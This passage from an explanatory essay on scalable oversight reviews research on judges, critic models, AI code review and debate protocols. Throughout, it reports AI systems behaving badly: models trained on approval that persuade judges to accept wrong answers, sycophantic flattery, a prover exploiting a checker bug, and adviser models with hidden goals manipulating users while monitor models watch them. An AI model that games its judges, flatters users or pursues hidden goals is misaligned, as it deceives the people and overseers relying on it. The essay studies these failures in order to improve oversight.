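The effect of expertise is harder to assess. The researchers trained 65 candidates and selected 45 of them as judges. The programmers knew the language they were judging, yet their false-positive rate rose by 18 points. But there were only ten programmers, and the statistical test for their group was borderline (p = 0.049). Experts in competitive programming might have done much better.

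A more recent study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), tested judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves. High-school graduates saw answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and, working back from the published accuracy, about 53% of the wrong ones. For the 25 who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer, these figures were 75% and 58%.

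Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their own figures are a little kinder. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 points and of wrong ones by about five, which could be chance with 100 wrong answers per group. So the explanations seem to have carried some information. Nobody had tuned them to win over these judges, and that may be an important difference from Wen and colleagues' arguments. (A fourth kind of help, arguments both for and against the answer, brought acceptance of wrong answers down to 47%.)

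The most serious objection is about the reward, and Wen and colleagues had partly tested it themselves. They ran the training again with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Flaws in the reward therefore caused much of the effect, as the critics say. But a reward built from the votes of people who can't check an answer will also have flaws, which more careful code won't remove.

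### Newer measurements

Later experiments mostly replace the human judge with a model, which costs less and allows cleaner comparisons. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. To keep accuracy low, he had them answer without step-by-step reasoning. The main model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When he rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

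Using a panel of judges helped only a little. Zhou had three models from different companies judge the wrong answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after, even though Zhou had trained the answering model against only one of the three judges.

He also explains why hard tasks are the most exposed. In the first section's notation (c for the share of correct answers, t and f for the shares of correct and wrong ones that the judge accepts), approval exceeds accuracy by

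(1 − c) · f − c · (1 − t)

which can never be more than 1 − c. A model that is right 20% of the time could have an approval rate up to 80 points above its accuracy, and Zhou's came within about six points of that. When he let the model reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only nine points.

The false-positive rate fell from 72% to 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. A judge that does this accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This method therefore offers little protection on problems the judge can't solve.

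Unlike the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the one in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded persuasion directly, by training Qwen3 models to change a simulated listener's mind. After 100 training steps, invented claims had risen from about one per game to more than six, and the models also invented more claims in kinds of game they had not trained on. Because persuasion was the goal, the result shows how readily a model learns to invent claims when doing so increases its reward, but not that RLHF normally has this effect.

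### Flattery

A judge may also prefer an answer because it agrees with or praises them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. By the earlier formula, training can greatly amplify even a slight preference of this kind.

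In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that limited flattery. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from training on the judgments of paid annotators, who have less reason to enjoy being flattered.

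Model judges can make similar mistakes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate human conversation, with a small Qwen model as the judge, produced long monologues, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. The researchers filtered out some of these patterns and added a reward based on length, but new patterns appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, was less susceptible, but they considered it too expensive to use in training.

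It is difficult to measure how sycophantic current models are, because sycophancy also has to be judged and judges disagree. *FIGS* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna answer 400 maths and medical questions and then objected to its answers. The study's own AI judge flagged 57 of the exchanges (14%) for giving way to the user in some form. An older test, applied to the same answers, also flagged 37 of those 57 with GPT-4o as the grader, but only 20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

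A model can be right to give way, since the user may be correct. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave way more often when an objection included more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. These longer objections still did more good on balance, but casual, assertive ones changed right and wrong answers alike. None of these tests compares the same model with and without RLHF, so they can't show how much of the behaviour comes from training on approval.

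### Rewards from automatic tests

For some tasks, developers can avoid relying on approval by rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests, its final answer matches a key, or Lean's kernel accepts its proof. The model then gains nothing by being persuasive. Zhou's control run and the perfect reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment both suggest that this works, at least on small models. It also helps indirectly, because a model that is right more often gives people fewer wrong answers to approve by mistake.

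But automatic tests can miss faults too. Wen and colleagues used one as their programming reward, and the model learned to pass the easy cases. As the section on Lean described, DeepSeek's prover exploited a bug in the software that checked its proofs. An answer key also doesn't test how a model reached its answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes maths solutions that jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. A final-answer test rewards these in full, so the researchers had experts and then Gemini 2.5 Pro look for them. They proposed scoring the reasoning against a rubric, which again requires a judge.

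A model trained only to be right doesn't necessarily learn to explain itself. With the perfect reward, the reading model chose better answers, but its arguments remained unconvincing and left many judges unsure, so someone without the answer key would have had trouble telling that it had improved.

Many tests rely on judgements people made earlier. The answer key for the reading task exists because several people read each passage without hurrying, which a developer can arrange for a few thousand questions. Nobody can write such a key for whether a research plan is promising or whether advice will turn out well in ten years, if careful experts with plenty of time would still disagree. For such work, developers still have to rely largely on approval, or hope that what a model learned on tasks with tests carries over.

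## Models that point out flaws for a human reviewer

When nobody can write an answer key, developers can try to help people judge better. One way is to have a model write a *critique*, an account of the flaws in an answer, and show it to the judge. With a critique, a judge may be able to confirm a flaw they would never have found alone.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files in the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2, whose locations start the same way. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but anyone can confirm it in a minute once it is pointed out. As with AI referees for mathematics, checking the objection is much quicker than checking the whole answer.

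### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on critiques written by people. They gave paid annotators a passage and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and asked them to list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some annotators worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any they agreed with.

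Annotators who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for annotators working alone. They also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Annotators may have reported more flaws partly because they adopted criticisms that were wrong. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and record what the flaw was. Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote the summaries also judged the annotators' other criticisms, and considered 73% valid without assistance and 71% with it. So the critiques helped annotators find flaws without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong criticisms, though annotators with critiques still missed more than half of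 the planted flaws.

The task was not very hard. Annotators needed at most ten minutes and could have read the whole passage. Most of the extra flaws they found were minor. Someone who can't follow an answer at all may also struggle to tell a good critique of it from a bad one.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A critique helps only if the model can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model writes answers, recognises bad ones and explains what is wrong with them. They had it write two answers to the same question, then chose between them at random, by the model's estimate of which was less likely to contain a flaw, or by its critiques. In the last method, the model criticised both answers, a person decided which criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious flaw.

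If a model's estimate of answer quality picks better answers than its critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. This was true for summaries, and the gap was about the same size in larger and smaller models. On two simpler tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading questions, the critiques picked better answers than the estimate did.

Part of the gap may be harmless. For instance, a model might recognise the writing style of a careless annotator and predict that the summary is poor without finding anything wrong with it. The gap is more worrying if a model can detect that an answer is bad for an important reason but doesn't give that reason. The judge then has no specific objection to check and must either trust the model's verdict or ignore it.

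### Why McAleese and colleagues planted bugs

Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique computer code. They used RLHF, so people had to judge the model's critiques. This brought back the original problem, because a contractor who can't find the bug in a program also can't tell whether a critique has missed it.

The researchers solved this by having contractors plant the bugs. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle error, and described the error as if they had caught it in a code review. To make sure the bug wasn't too easy to find, the contractor was also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program.

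The person who planted the bug knows where it is and can quickly tell whether a critique mentions it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

For comparison, the researchers asked contractors from the pool that had helped train ChatGPT to review the same kind of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Most of the contractors' reviews were shorter, and some contractors did not know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues believe some people could surely beat these models, but the contractors were the ones whose judgement was shaping ChatGPT.

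Planted bugs also have drawbacks as a test. They show whether a critic finds one particular error but not how many others it misses, and people don't make the same mistakes as models. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the errors were planted, but 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the errors itself. The programs were also short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines.

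In another test, researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, decided it deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. CriticGPT accounts for some of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much its critiques helped people, because CriticGPT also selected which answers they reviewed.

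### Bugs found and bugs invented

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but it will also invent more bugs. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 programs each contain one serious bug. Suppose also that a reviewer takes ten minutes to check each claim, confirms 90% of the real bugs and wrongly accepts 10% of the invented ones.

| | Cautious critic | Talkative critic |
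|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 100 | 160 |
| Invented bugs reported | 50 | 640 |
| Real bugs the reviewer confirms | 90 | 144 |
| Invented bugs the reviewer accepts | 5 | 64 |
| Reviewer's time | 25 hours | 133 hours |

With the talkative critic, the reviewer catches 54 more real bugs but spends 108 more hours, or two hours per extra bug. That may be worthwhile for a bank's payment system but not for a website's colour scheme. The benefit also depends on the reviewer. A tired reviewer who accepts 30% of the talkative critic's invented bugs would accept 192 of them, more than the 144 real bugs they confirm.

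McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching real flaws and inventing false ones without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each with the reward model, and added a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real flaws but also invented more. They did not know which bonus size would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting data and training a separate model for each size.

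When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments but rarely added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote without its help.

### Helping people without misleading them

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, introduced in the first section, Jain and colleagues looked for a way to combine people with an AI that outperforms them on average. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced its verdict with the human majority vote.

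This happened for 280 sentences, on which people did better than the AI. Using people's verdicts for those sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

They then gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the AI's own verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

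Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. This is *over-reliance*, or accepting an AI's errors that people would have avoided on their own. On these sentences, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters with the search results and quotations decided the 280 sentences by majority vote. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since many raters had already done the task. In a later round, practised raters with no help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference in that round, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

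On harder questions about AI safety, Shi and colleagues found little benefit from combining people and AI. In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The raters' majority answer was right 61.7% of the time, almost the same as the 62.5% without help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the others. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

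Sometimes the correct answer was on the list, but Sonnet had ranked another answer first. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying models and 16% of the time in one about emotional conversations. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, and the answers appeared in random order, so the short reasons may have misled them.

Choosing between the human and AI answers also added almost nothing to accuracy. Somebody who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the researchers tried several selection rules in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of assistance, and even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources alone.

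Neither source indicated clearly enough when it was wrong. Between an answer Sonnet got right and one it got wrong, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the one it got right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure, applied to agreement among the human raters, was 64%. The fact-checking AI had a more useful measure of confidence, and its designers tested it on one kind of task.

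### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers now face this problem every day. When they want to change a program, they submit a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer using AI.

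The company reached that point in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

The share of changes that developers later reversed and the share that needed fixing both stayed flat. This is encouraging, but with twice as many changes, it still means roughly twice as many reversals. Both measures also include only the faults that somebody noticed. An approval without comment could mean that an AI reviewer had already dealt with the problems, or that nobody had read the code. The company could find out by planting known bugs in some pull requests, counting how many of those its reviewers approve, and removing the bugs before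 release.

Using AI to review code does not seem to solve the workload problem by itself. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may partly be because overloaded developers are more likely to turn to AI, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless. In interviews, developers described shallow and skipped reviews and worried about relying too much on the tools.

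Of the developers asked, 71% agreed that their reviews now focus more on design and on what a change is meant to achieve, while 14% disagreed. Most also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. An AI reviewer may catch small errors first, but it can't tell what the team wanted unless somebody has written that down.

There is also some evidence that people review AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Reviewing AI-written code can also take more work. *Who Pays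 the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which code written by AI went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people.

Organisations disagree about whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while Debian, which develops a free operating system, requires human review of every change.

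A compromise is to involve people only in a few important decisions. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science studies, either with no human involvement or with a person approving the research question, the method and the final publication. Experts found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. The supervised runs also used fixed code for the statistics, so the difference can't all be attributed to human approval, though a smaller experiment suggested that both changes helped. The 16% figure also overstates how reliable the supervised work was. Experts judged that 35% of the supervised runs lacked a credible way of establishing cause and effect, so the failure count presumably leaves out weak studies that a person had stopped.

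### When the critic is wrong too

The main objection to AI critics is that they may miss the same mistakes as the model they check if both learned from similar text. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but about 0.41 for a model and a human majority. A model from another company is therefore a worse substitute for a human checker than you would expect from its accuracy alone.

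A critic can still be useful when it shares its training with the model it reviews. In the summary experiment, the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, and the critiques helped people find flaws in the summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster.

A critic could also talk a judge out of a correct view. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite use, in which a second model warns people that the first is manipulating them. They had 120 people consult an AI adviser on decisions such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a "warden", the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. It read the conversation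 and could send them private advice, but could not block the adviser's messages.

Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and could have been due to chance there. In simulations where AI models also played the users, even wardens much weaker than the adviser cut its success rate by about 21 percentage points on average. A critic may therefore not need to be as capable as the model it watches, at least when the task is to notice manipulation.

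The warden also raised false alarms, like a critic that invents bugs. In hiring, for example, it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. When the advisers were honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one.

Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common dishonest advisers are. The warden prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a dishonest adviser and causes about nine in every 100 with an honest one. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the warden is worth using only when more than about one adviser in five is dishonest. The threshold may be lower, because some false alarms did little damage. In a task about giving a coding assistant file access, users who received an unnecessary warning typically offered narrower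 access, which was often enough for the job.

The experiment tested deliberate manipulation but not honest mistakes that both models would make. It also used an honest warden. If the warden had a hidden goal, its private messages would be a good way to pursue it, and the user would need another model to challenge those messages.

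## Debates between models before a judge who lacks the text

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Irving and colleagues, who proposed this in 2018, wanted to train models on the judge's verdicts. They hoped a judge could settle questions far beyond the judge's own ability, because the debaters would narrow the disagreement to a point the judge could check.

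### Halving a computation of 1,024 steps

Suppose a computation applies a simple rule to a number 1,024 times, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice says the result is 417, and Bob says it is 902. They agree on the starting number. Alice then has to state the number after 512 steps. If Bob accepts it, the dispute is about the second half of the computation. If he rejects it, the dispute is about the first half.

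They then do the same with the disputed half, and so on. If Alice made a mistake at step 700 and Bob is honest, the debate goes like this:

| Round | Alice gives the number after step | Bob | Disputed stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 672 to 704 |
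| 6 | 688 | accepts | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | rejects | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 699 to 700 |

The two now agree on the number after step 699 and disagree on the number after step 700. The judge applies the rule once and sees that Alice is wrong. Ten more rounds would be enough for a computation of a million steps.

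If Alice's final number is false, lying about the intermediate numbers won't help her. An honest Bob accepts only true numbers, so the disputed stretch always starts with a true number and ends with a false one. When only one step is left in dispute, that step must be wrong. If Alice is honest and Bob is lying, the last step is correct and the judge sides with Alice.

The judge checks one step instead of 1,024, so small risks of error don't add up as they do for the referee of a long proof. But a liar can influence which step the judge sees. A judge who is right about 99% of steps could still decide every debate wrongly if the liar knows which steps the judge gets wrong and puts the mistake in one of them.

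The method also requires both debaters to know the correct number after any step, and each step must give the same result every time. Few real questions meet these conditions, but Irving and colleagues think the same narrowing can work in ordinary language. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Comparing the two places in full would take very long, but the judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point they can settle.

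### What a limited judge can decide

A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P without help and questions in NP when given a certificate. In a debate where Alice makes one statement x and Bob gives one reply y, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge sides with Alice?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

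If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomially growing memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. Such a claim has no known short proof that a judge could check, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules.

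Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy. It assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. For real debates, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested by experiment in each setting.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents arguing for different digits chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and the researchers stress that debate works only if the debaters can't reveal anything false.

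### When the honest debater can't find the mistake

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous phrase and later changed its meaning, their rules for AI debates let the opponent question a copy of that debater saved when it made the statement. But they had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the argument contains a mistake but neither knows where.

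One example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Tests show that it is not prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But to say which, they would have to know roughly where the factors lie, and nobody has found them.

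This breaks the halving method, which worked because Bob always knew the correct number at the midpoint. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

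A dishonest debater can pick a relevant claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argue from it, and then defend it with another claim of the same kind. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is one in 1,024. The argument is almost certainly wrong, but any particular claim could easily be right, so the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

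An honest debater may say that a long argument contains a mistake without being able to find it, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and at most one mistake, a judge who checks one step at random will almost always find that step sound, whether or not the argument contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be reliable for arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments, partly because experts often know things from experience that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step.

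### Two ways around obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with an amount of work that grows only polynomially, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. When a model drafts a long contract, for example, a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

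Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems allow for steps that depend on human judgement, which can vary from one occasion to the next. The classical results about a single prover answering a checker's questions don't extend to such steps, but the team showed that competition between two provers can overcome this limitation. They also formalised one of their main theorems in Lean.

A debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, even though the person will look at very few of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

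In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to splitting a claim into parts. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

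In the RSA example, Bob could assign middling probabilities to both of Alice's claims. To win, Alice would have to show that one of those probabilities is too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does.

But Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 claims to be true, and their errors are independent. If each claim is 99.99% likely to be true, the argument holds with a probability of about 90%. At 99.9% per claim, that probability is only 37%, and few judges could tell those two levels of certainty apart. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities, such as the case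 for a program supported by many overlapping tests. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects even true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

This work also shows how hard proofs are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

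### Stories the judge hasn't read

Most early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, with quotations from the story. Other people judged these arguments without full access to the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, each side made its case once. In the second study, each side could also reply to the other. Neither format made judges more accurate than they were without arguments.

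Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were again people who had the story, but the debates could run longer, and the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In this study, the adviser's answer was wrong half the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

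In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the story from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Judges who had a single adviser instead of a debate did worse when that adviser was a stronger model, because they agreed with it more often, including when it was wrong. In debates, judges got better at finding the truth when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

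*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to other tasks, with weaker models judging debates between stronger ones. On reading questions, the judge could not see the text. On mathematics, code, logic and image tasks, nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the reading questions, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

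This pattern suggests that hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability. A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, and a genuine quotation supplies some of it in a form the judge can understand as well as the debater can. But someone who doesn't know geometry would gain little from a quotation from the Kepler proof, because they could read the whole proof and still not know whether it was right. Hiding the text also keeps unaided judges close to chance, so almost any true information will improve their score.

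Still, the experiments resemble some real oversight. An engineer who can't read a million lines of code may well understand the ten lines that a debater points to. The hidden-text results are encouraging for that engineer, whose problem is lack of time.

### What people already knew, and what they wanted to confirm

The comparison with a single adviser can also make debate look better than it is. If the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees will score 50%. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so if a model answers honestly and is right 90% of the time, the same judge will score 90%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no public test in which human judges did better with another method than with a frontier model as an open consultant.

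Recchia and colleagues first re-examined Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. The study tested assistance rather than debate, and it seemed to show that people could get good answers out of a model by questioning it carefully. Recchia and colleagues looked at 399 of the conversations about general-knowledge exam questions and found that participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Conversations that ended with the right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended with the wrong one.

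Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. A pair can outscore both partners this way even if the person has no skill at judging the model's answers. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 60% of the rest right, the pair scores 72%. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, and the person adds almost nothing.

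The number of turns is only indirect evidence for this explanation, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of Anthropic's study, which used QuALITY stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants couldn't have known those answers beforehand, and the number of turns made no significant difference in that half.

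For their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from memory, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each of 192 online participants got four questions with two possible answers each, and could chat with GPT-3.5 about them. The model's own first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

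Participants who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's first answers. Those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from 75%. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Participants who saw both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. The odds they gave it roughly tripled during the task, while the other group's rose about fivefold.

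Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A more consistent model would make fewer such slips, even when it was wrong.

Judges had much more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

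| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, plus GPT-4's list of questions to research | 73% |
| Ten people with online research only | 73% |

That research didn't make people more accurate than the model they were checking. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with a list did slightly but significantly worse than those without one. Experts later reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In a second wave, participants got a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the lists made no significant difference.

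People were also more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

A person who looks for a contradiction in an answer and finds none has some reason to trust it more. But if people weighed their evidence correctly, their log-odds on wrong answers would fall on average, because those who found the error would lose more confidence than the others gained. In the experiment, the log-odds rose, so people must have given too much weight to evidence that happened to fit the answer.

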